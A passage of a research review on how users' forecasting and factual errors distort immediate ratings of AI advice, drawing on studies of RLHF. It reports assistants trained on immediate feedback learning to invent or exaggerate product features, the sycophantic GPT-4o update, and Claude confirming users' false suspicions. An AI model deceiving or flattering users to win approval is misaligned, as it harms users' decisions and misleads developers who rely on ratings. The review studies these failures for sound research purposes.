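The slopes that Moeck and colleagues report and the spread of the ratings imply within-person correlations of about 0.3 for days (using end-of-day recollection) and 0.5 for unpleasant events. If a person were choosing between those days or events, they would rank about 60% of pairs of days and about two-thirds of pairs of events correctly. Errors in measuring feelings lower the correlations, so people may do somewhat better.

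The correlation in the formula must be across one person's options. The figures of 0.61 to 0.84 from the study of the September 11 attacks do not belong in it, because they are slopes across people. The formula also assumes that the two options are a random pair, but real choices are often between the two most attractive options, which are likely to be closer together than a random pair.

People are more likely to rank two options correctly when the options differ more in value. If predicted and true values have a correlation of 0.6, someone comparing two options whose true values are 0.2 standard deviations apart will get the order right only 54% of the time, compared with 86% when they are 2 standard deviations apart. Most of her mistakes therefore involve options of similar value. These percentages measure only how often she is right, so a harmless mistake between two similar flats counts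 as much as a disastrous one between two jobs.

The formula also does not distinguish noise from option-specific errors that many raters share, even though only the shared errors remain when a developer combines thousands of comparisons.

### Disappointment without bias

A person whose forecasts are right on average should still expect disappointment if she always picks the option with the highest forecast. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and explained that it occurs because an option is more likely to have the highest forecast if she happened to overestimate it.

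If three flats would make her equally happy, and her forecasts are unbiased with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest forecast will be 0.85 points too high on average. It will be 0.56 points too high with two flats and 1.54 with ten. If she picks the flat with the highest forecast, she will probably be disappointed, although no other flat would have made her happier.

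Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if a person's forecasts are unbiased and she chooses the option with the highest forecast, her average overestimate of that option is zero or more. Its forecast is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. She therefore overestimates it by at least as much as she overestimates the best option, and her average overestimate of the best option is zero.

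Larger differences between the flats reduce the disappointment. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected their original figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Choosing the option with the highest forecast leads to less disappointment when the options share the same errors. Suppose someone choosing a flat is in a good mood and overestimates by the same amount how happy each one would make her. That error does not change which flat comes first. She will still be disappointed, but because of her mood rather than the selection.

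The optimizer's curse could explain why a user who asked an assistant for ten places to live, and moved to the one that sounded best, later lowers her rating of the advice. Her disappointment would not show that another place on the list was better. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes the same distinction between an over-optimistic estimate and a bad decision. The curse doesn't explain most of the evidence for the impact bias, because it applies when people choose the option they expect to enjoy most. Voters did not choose the election's winner that way, and a lottery assigned Harvard students to their houses.

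Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat forecasts with some scepticism and move each one towards what a person would have expected before looking closely at the option. Suppose she expects a typical town to bring her a happiness of 5. She forecasts 7 for a town she knows well and 8 for one she has seen only in photographs. If her forecasts of familiar towns deserve 80% of their distance from 5, and her forecasts of unfamiliar ones only 30%, the adjusted figures are

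- familiar town: 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6
- unfamiliar town: 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9

The familiar town now comes first. The order would not have changed if both forecasts had deserved the same discount. Noise can therefore change which option a person should choose when some forecasts are noisier than others, and simply picking the highest forecast favours the options the person knows least about.

Ben-Haim objects to this remedy because people may not know which probabilities to use. The woman in Leeds has probably never recorded how her forecasts about towns turned out, so she would have to guess how much to discount them.

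### Which of the three biases can reverse a ranking?

If people exaggerate how every option will make them feel by the same factor, the impact bias doesn't change the order of the options unless they also have to weigh a drawback. But people seem to exaggerate their reactions to bad events more than to good ones, and this can reverse a choice that involves risk.

Suppose a new job has an even chance of raising someone's happiness by 4 points or lowering it by 3, compared with staying put. The average gain is 0.5 points, so the job is worth taking. If she expects both effects to be twice as large as they would be, she predicts an average gain of 1 point and still takes it. If she predicts the good outcome correctly but expects the bad one to lower her happiness by 4.5 points, she predicts an average loss of 0.25 and turns the job down. The impact bias can also change which option comes first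 when people would cope better with one option (such as a poster they have to keep) than with another (such as a poster they can exchange).

The **focusing illusion** produces option-specific errors whenever the options differ on the attribute that gets too much attention. In the earlier example of the two flats, the renter overestimated the harbour flat by 2.0 points and underestimated the quiet one by 0.8. Together these errors exceeded the quiet flat's true lead of 0.9. The order reverses only if the overweighted attribute favours the worse option and the extra weight is large enough to overcome the better option's lead.

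**Projection bias.** Projection bias can reverse the order only if the options would rank differently in the present state and the future one. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues,

predicted difference = (1 − α) × (future difference) + α × (present difference)

If the same option is better in both states, both differences have the same sign, and the predicted difference has that sign too for any α between 0 and 1. The hungry person in the earlier example could choose wrongly only because the snack was better while she was hungry and worse once she was full.

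A forecasting error can change which option comes first when a user asks an assistant about resigning after an argument, because she may rank her options differently once she calms down. She would probably rank methods for descaling a kettle the same way in either mood.

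## How a prediction enters the rating of an AI answer

A forecasting error can distort a rating only if the rater makes a forecast, and people can rate many AI answers without making one. For example, someone who asks for a joke already knows whether it made her laugh when she rates it.

| Request | What makes the answer good | When the user can tell | Forecast needed for an immediate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
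| A joke | She finds it funny | On reading it | None |
| Code she can run at once | It works | After running it | None, if she runs it first |
| Advice about taking a job | What happens afterwards and how it feels | Months later | Events and feelings |
| A companion to talk to every evening | What months of conversations do to her life | After months | Feelings and habits |

Whether a rating involves a prediction depends on the rater as well as the request. A user who presses thumbs-up before running the code is guessing that it works, and a paid rater has to guess whether a stranger would laugh at a joke. A user can report whether she enjoyed this evening's conversation with an AI companion, but she has to predict whether talking to it every evening will be good for her.

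Requests that need a forecast seem to have become more common. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

### Wrong about events or wrong about feelings

The woman in Leeds can be wrong about Bristol in two ways. She makes a factual error if she expects something that won't happen, such as finding a cheap flat or making close friends by summer. She makes an affective error if she correctly predicts what will happen but misjudges how it will make her feel. Research on the impact bias, the focusing illusion and projection bias is evidence only of affective errors, so it gives no reason to expect a user to believe a false statement about rents.

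Both errors can affect the same forecast:

predicted happiness = sum over outcomes of (believed chance of the outcome × predicted happiness if it happens)

Suppose her happiness in Bristol will depend on whether she makes close friends there, and her happiness would be 6 out of 10 if she stayed in Leeds. The assistant has told her that most people settle in quickly, so she overestimates her chances of making close friends. She also overestimates how happy they would make her.

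| | Chance of close friends | Happiness with them | Happiness without them | Expected happiness in Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 7 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Her prediction | 80% | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Prediction with the facts corrected | 40% | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Prediction with the feelings corrected | 80% | 7 | 4 | 6.4 |

In this example, she would stay in Leeds if she learned her true chances, but not if she corrected only her forecast of her feelings. But if she expected a happiness of 10 with friends instead of 8, she would still predict 6.4 for Bristol after learning her true chances, and she would move.

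An assistant can cause either error. It can understate the rents, which leads her to make a factual mistake, or describe the harbour so vividly that she may give the view too much weight. A fact-checker would catch the false rents but not the harbour description, because it is accurate.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured errors in predicting both a fact, the time a task takes, and a feeling, the mental effort it needs. They asked people to predict both for simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with and without an AI chatbot. Other people then did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot, and reported their effort on a seven-point scale.

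| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI (seconds) | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Time with AI (seconds) | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved (seconds) | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People overestimated the time saved about sevenfold because they didn't realise how long it takes to write a prompt and read the reply. They also overestimated the effort saved, by a little under half, because they expected working alone to feel harder than it did. This second error resembles the impact bias.

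The factual error was also more likely to lead people to the wrong choice. On the easier tasks, people who used the chatbot took about 10 seconds longer than people who didn't, so using it to save time would have been a mistake. Using it to save effort would have been right on average, since it did reduce effort, though by less than people expected. All the tasks were short, however, and the chatbot might save much more time on longer ones.

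Experience did not correct the factual error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and believed more strongly that it was faster. They may not have noticed how long they spent typing, and they had not timed themselves doing the same tasks alone.

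### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, gave a mathematical account of how an assistant can inflate its own ratings. In their model, a user talks to an assistant and then acts, and her actions lead to a series of rewards. Her utility is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

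U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step after the conversation, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so an immediate rating must use an estimate. The foresight value is the utility expected under the user's own beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model, which predicts what will happen to the user. The assistant's answer cannot influence how this model represents the facts.

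Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails to meet the shopper's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. If the assistant falsely tells her that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure this is true, her foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| Assistant's answer | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
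|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K (false) | Buys it | 0.8 | −1 |

Training the assistant on foresight values makes the false answer more likely. No television would suit this shopper, so a truthful answer cannot score above 0, and the assistant can get a higher rating only by raising her expectations. It doesn't have to intend to deceive her, because training reinforces whatever raters score highly. Liang and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

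With hindsight values, the assistant gains nothing by raising a shopper's expectations. Its answer still affects what she buys, as it should, but it can't change the simulated television's resolution if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. This is true even if the world model makes mistakes, though an assistant could still learn to recommend products that the world model overrates.

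These definitions cover only factual errors. Both values use the user's true preferences to turn outcomes into utility, so the shopper can be wrong about the resolution but not about how much she would enjoy it. If the woman in Leeds correctly expects lonely evenings in Bristol but underestimates how much they will bother her, her foresight value is the same as her hindsight value. Liang and colleagues note that a user's internal state could include her emotions or what she is paying attention to, but they do not model the errors these might cause when she predicts her feelings.

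### How much of the outcome a rater has to see

A rater can see only some of what follows from an answer. Liang and colleagues worked out how far her comparison of two courses of events could be wrong if she sees only the first N steps after the conversation. The unseen rewards begin at step N + 1. If the rewards at any step can differ by at most R, the unseen part can change the comparison by at most

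γ^(N+1)R + γ^(N+2)R + … = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this gives 9 points at N = 0, and the total difference between two courses of events can be at most 10.

The researchers then used this bound to calculate how often the rater would prefer each course of events. Suppose one is truly better by 0.5 points, and the chance that she prefers it follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If she saw everything, she would prefer it 62% of the time.

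| Steps seen (N) | Largest possible error in points | Chance that she prefers the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 20 | About 1.1 | 36% to 83% |
| 50 | About 0.05 | 61% to 63% |

Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N = 0. The bound of 9 points is a worst case, so it doesn't show that immediate ratings are usually wrong. A rater who forecasts accurately has no error, even if she has seen very little.

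The more the distant future matters, the more steps a rater needs to see. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, two courses of events can differ by up to 100 points, and up to 60 of those can come after the first 50 steps. If each step is a month, the woman who moved to Bristol in April and rates the advice in September has seen only six steps, and up to 94 points are still unseen.

The theorem also assumes that the rater is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she is more likely to choose the course of events with the higher total reward and that her mistakes are random. Such a rater adds up everything she has seen, with the correct discount. The colonoscopy patients did not, since the length of the procedure barely affected their overall ratings. Showing people like them more of the outcome would not remove that error. The theorem's rater also sees what happens under both options, but the woman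 in Bristol will never see the year she would have had in Leeds.

### What changes when raters see two answers

Raters usually compare two answers, while a user usually reads only one. People who compare options side by side tend to overestimate how much differences of degree will matter, an error called distinction bias. This bias could affect training data even when the raters have all the facts right.

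Suppose one answer about Bristol lists twelve neighbourhoods and another lists five. A rater who sees both may strongly prefer the longer list, but a user who received only the shorter one might not miss the other seven. Length, warmth and confidence are matters of degree, so raters may give them too much weight. Hsee and Zhang's theory implies that raters are better at judging differences of kind, such as whether code runs or fails.

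*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when language models do the rating, as they often do in place of people. Even when two answers were equally good, the models tended to favour assertive, wordy or sycophantic ones instead of calling a tie, although they were told to judge only how well each answer did what the user had asked. These features influenced them less when they scored each answer separately. The models were not predicting their own feelings, so this isn't distinction bias in Hsee and Zhang's sense and is only indirect evidence about people.

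Comparisons can also help raters. Someone who reads only a cheerful answer about Bristol may not notice that it leaves out the lonely evenings, but she would notice if a more cautious answer beside it mentioned them. For advice, this benefit could outweigh the harm from distinction bias.

### What users say they want from writing help

A developer can also ask users directly what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) compared people's explanations with their choices. They showed descriptions of imaginary emails to 50 people who handle email at work. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Each person saw 15 pairs and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI help with.

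The effort an email needed was the best predictor of how strongly people preferred help with it, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation for urgency was about zero, but when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average.

The researchers then tested how well different weightings of the four factors predicted the choices. Weights based on participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of them correctly, slightly fewer than equal weights did (58.9%). Weights based on participants' choices predicted 61.3%.

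This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Urgency and effort had similar average ranks (2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is the most important), so participants did not think that effort was unimportant. The weights based on choices also had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the choices they were trying to predict. Nobody received help with an email, so the study could not test whether people mispredicted how they would feel about that help. It shows that people can be wrong about why they prefer something, which is a reason to trust comparisons more than explanations.

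Later explanations may be even less reliable. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but 66% of them mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that people would rather say they need help with a deadline than admit they want to avoid effort. However, the survey answers covered almost three times as many themes on average, which could explain much of the increase.

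### Rating a model against expectations

Ratings can also depend on what people expected of the assistant before they used it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, with 162 people and six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before using a model, each person saw a page describing it. The description was accurate for a third of them, while the others saw a description of a better or worse model from the same family. They then used the model to create an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

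People who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The model's actual capability affected the quality of the work, but the descriptions made no significant difference.

The researchers also looked at what predicted the change in each person's impressions. They used two questionnaires, one on how useful and easy to use the model seemed and one on its intelligence.

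| Predictor | Link with change in perceived usefulness and ease | Link with change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The figures are standardised, so 0.47 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor was associated with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in the impression. Neither figure for the quality of the work was statistically significant.

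The weak link between ratings and quality may be partly due to the difficulty of measuring quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The links between ratings and expectations may look stronger than they are, because people who like a model are more likely to say it met their expectations. Still, the lasting effect of the descriptions is good evidence that expectations influence ratings, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

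These were expectations about a model's ability rather than forecasts of how someone would feel, but they matter for hindsight ratings too. If people judge advice by whether the outcome met their expectations, the woman in Bristol may give a low rating to an assistant that promised too much, even if moving was the right choice. An assistant that promised less could get a higher rating for the same recommendation and outcome. This would discourage assistants from exaggerating, but it would make hindsight ratings a poor guide to which recommendation was best.

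### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI relied partly on users' immediate approval when it trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and when it decided to release it. The company says the clicks it used in training "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Before releasing a new version, it tests the model on a small number of users and looks at their clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they use the model.

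OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) supports this account. For the article, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the trial preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. After the release, teams at the company concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the conversations users liked.

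According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Projection bias could make an angry user approve of such answers, but OpenAI's account doesn't show why users liked the model.

The correction did not come from hindsight ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and decided by Sunday that something was wrong, too soon for most advice to have had its full effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that vocal users complained about the flattery right away, so these users could recognise the problem before seeing how the advice turned out. The daily return rate covers a longer period than a single rating, but it had been misleading. People may come back to an assistant because they enjoy it, whether or not its advice turns out well.

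Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the version the company had restored was one of those updates.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, but it did not explain how it would measure this.

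OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also announced a change in how ChatGPT responds to important personal decisions. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons instead of giving her an answer. This could make it easier for her to notice what her forecast leaves out, although she would still have to predict her own feelings.

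OpenAI trained GPT-5, which came out the same month, directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

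This method doesn't require waiting months for a hindsight rating, but it addresses only flattery and unwarranted agreement. An assistant could describe a job in Bristol accurately, without flattering the woman in Leeds, and she could still approve of its advice because she overestimates how happy the move will make her.

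## Immediate approval compared with later outcomes of AI advice

A user may approve of bad advice because she misjudges how she will feel later, believes something false, or likes agreement. The main studies that compare approval of AI answers with another measure of their quality provide strong evidence of false beliefs and some evidence of a liking for agreement. They provide much less evidence about affective forecasting errors because they did not ask users to predict their own feelings.

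### Training an adviser on satisfaction

Liang and colleagues argued that a rating given before the outcome rewards an assistant for raising expectations. They tested this by training small language models to recommend products, restaurants or online courses. In each conversation, the model had a table of prices and features for three options, such as whether a television had 8K resolution or a restaurant had a gluten-free menu. The user could not see the features and had to ask about them. Sometimes the table left a feature unspecified, so the model did not have the answer either.

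A larger language model played the user. It talked to the adviser, chose one of the options or none, and then picked which of two such conversations provided better service. In the immediate condition, it made this comparison before receiving any information about the outcome. In the simulated-hindsight condition, it first received some information about the outcome, such as whether the television bought met the user's requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of the three settings.

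They also calculated the true utility of each choice on the scale from the earlier television example, where buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase that was not the cheapest scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. For example, paying £1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost £800 would score 0.8.

In the shopping setting, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, which eventually fell below zero, meaning the average user would have done better to buy nothing. The adviser had learned to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones. Training on simulated hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility. The restaurant and course settings showed the same contrast.

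Models trained only on shopping tasks also behaved differently on other tasks. On a standard set of tests called TrustLLM, the original model's average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44. It was 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, rose from 0.685 to 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and fell to 0.667 after training on simulated hindsight.

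These experiments isolate factual error because the simulated user had no feelings to mispredict. They are weaker evidence about commercial assistants because the advisers had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the researchers trained them on a single kind of feedback, while commercial developers combine several.

### Two hundred shoppers

A simulated user might be easier to fool than a person, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each participant imagined shopping for an item that had to meet a requirement set by the researchers. Participants could ask a chatbot about the required feature and the price, and received answers that one of two models had written in advance, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on simulated hindsight.

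Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
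| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two models' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people using each model. Participants did not clearly prefer the misleading model, but they did not rate it lower either, so their ratings would have given a developer no reason to correct it. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the other model, but not among those who used the misleading one.

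The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 reflects a factual error. Between the two ratings, buyers learned only one fact, which determined whether their purchase had any value. The second rating was therefore almost certain to follow true utility more closely than the first.

The purchases were hypothetical, so participants could not find out whether a sharper picture gave them less pleasure than they had expected. Likewise, the woman in Leeds could learn the true rents in Bristol and still not know how lonely evenings there would feel.

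The second rating could also miss some factual errors. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so if the chatbot had wrongly told a shopper that no television was suitable, she would not have found out.

### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

The shoppers learned the truth within minutes because the researchers told them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognise an unreliable assistant without being told.

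In their third experiment, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. Then 203 of them discussed five of the questions with a language model. For the first four, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. About half the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer with every student.

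| | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the unreliable model. Among students who didn't see them, the model's record made no significant difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). Two earlier experiments, in which the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, gave a similar result. When students saw the correct answers, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for the one that had always been right. When they didn't, both models persuaded about 90%.

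The students' opinions of the model followed the same pattern. In the experiment with feedback, they rated their likelihood of relying on its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 when it had always been wrong and 4.1 when it had always been right. In the experiment without feedback, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, and the difference was not significant. Those students suspected that the unreliable model made more mistakes but followed its advice anyway. A developer relying on their ratings would have had little warning that every answer in the first four conversations was wrong.

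Feedback did not protect students from every false claim. In the third experiment, a false claim from the model with the perfect record led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been sure of. They had learned how reliable the model had been, but that did not tell them whether this claim was true.

These errors are factual, because each question had a correct answer that didn't depend on how anyone would feel. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and the students had little at stake. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned who received it in the third experiment.

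People who ask for advice rarely get clear feedback on it. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late and have many causes, and that some questions about relationships or politics never get a definite answer.

The researchers also analysed what the models had said in all four experiments. Models that flattered a participant in their first message were more likely to persuade her, even after the researchers controlled for whether she had opened by disagreeing. This is only a correlation, but flattery might persuade people without improving the argument.

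### When the assistant disagrees

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested more directly whether people prefer an agreeable assistant. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, the soft-sycophantic version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the hard-sycophantic version to agree with users even if that meant getting facts wrong. The baseline version had no special instructions.

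The four versions answered ordinary knowledge questions about equally well, scoring 53–54% on a test called MMLU-Pro. They differed greatly on another test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

In one study, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rated that version on five-point scales. In a second study, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback.

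| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with objective version | Respect compared with objective version | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 | 0.24 |

People rated the objective version as less satisfying and less respectful than each of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. On three tests where a neutral model would agree with users' stated views about 50% of the time, the baseline already agreed 72–80% of the time, so making it more agreeable may have added nothing people noticed or wanted.

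The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so judging by the grades, the objective version was no less useful for this task. However, the tasks were fairly easy, and the study could have missed a small difference in quality. The email writers were also different people from those whose ratings appear in the table, so the study does not show that anyone disliked an assistant that had helped them just as much.

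Naveed and Fain's study also does not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from a test with simulated users and the policy questions had no correct answer. The most likely explanation for people's preference is that they like being agreed with, though they may have objected to how the objective version expressed its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so they cannot separate the two effects.

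The ratings can be explained without an affective forecasting error, because people were rating a conversation they had just had. They might still have come to value it more later. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. Someone about to leave Leeds might find such doubts unpleasant at first and be grateful for them six months later, but the researchers did not ask for a second rating.

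### Ratings of harmful conversations with Claude

Little depended on the answers in these experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- **Beliefs:** the conversation could lead a user to believe something false, for instance because Claude confirms a suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her.
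- **Value judgements:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** Claude takes over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as writing the message that ends a relationship.

The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

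To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in risky conversations with the share in the whole collection.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-ups compared with the whole collection |
|---|---|
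| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement or acted against her own values | Much lower |

Approval was higher in conversations with any of the three kinds of risk, and this was consistent across subjects. The difference between the last two rows suggests that approval depends on whether users discover the harm. In about 50 conversations that the researchers summarised together, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs, and many seemed to have acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or cancelling subscriptions. Most still held these beliefs. In another 50 or so, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many expressed regret, typically with comments such as "I should have listened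 to my own intuition".

Asking for ratings later would not necessarily reveal the harm when a user has adopted a false belief. A woman who wrongly believes that her sister is plotting against her may be even more grateful to Claude after cutting off contact. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actions against the user's own values in 0.018%. Among the cases they could detect, the harm that users still approved of was therefore more than twice as common as the harm they tended to regret.

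The low ratings in the last row are less informative than they seem because the researchers identified those conversations partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The high ratings in the second row do not have this problem, since a conversation could show signs of a false belief without the user complaining.

Studying one conversation at a time also misses much of what happens afterward. A user who sends a message and loses a friend may never tell Claude, in which case her thumbs-up stands and the researchers see no sign of harm. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they do not show how she would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study is therefore good evidence that users often approve of risky conversations, but not that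 they approve because of the risk.

Most of the false beliefs came from factual errors combined with a tendency to agree. Claude seldom invented these beliefs and more often confirmed what users already suspected, usually at their request.

The regretted messages are the best candidates for an affective forecasting error. Someone who is angry with her sister could approve of a harsh draft because of projection bias and regret it once she is calm. But the researchers had no record of what users expected to feel. Some users may have regretted a message because the other person blocked them, which would mean they mispredicted that person's reaction rather than their own feelings.

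Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour risky ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set did not change the share of risky answers much.

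### Two or three weeks after the advice

To learn whether advice makes people feel better, researchers have to contact them again after they have had time to act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, 2,302 adults in the UK each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

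By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, 59.5% had followed advice about their hobbies. People were about as likely to follow advice on serious matters as on trivial ones. More than 60% of participants followed the advice even when language models rated the stakes as high.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires about mood, health and well-being into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the control group. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Advice about personal problems therefore did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies, and any advantage was probably very small.

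Every participant had a conversation, so the trial cannot rule out that both kinds helped. That seems unlikely, because well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its original level.

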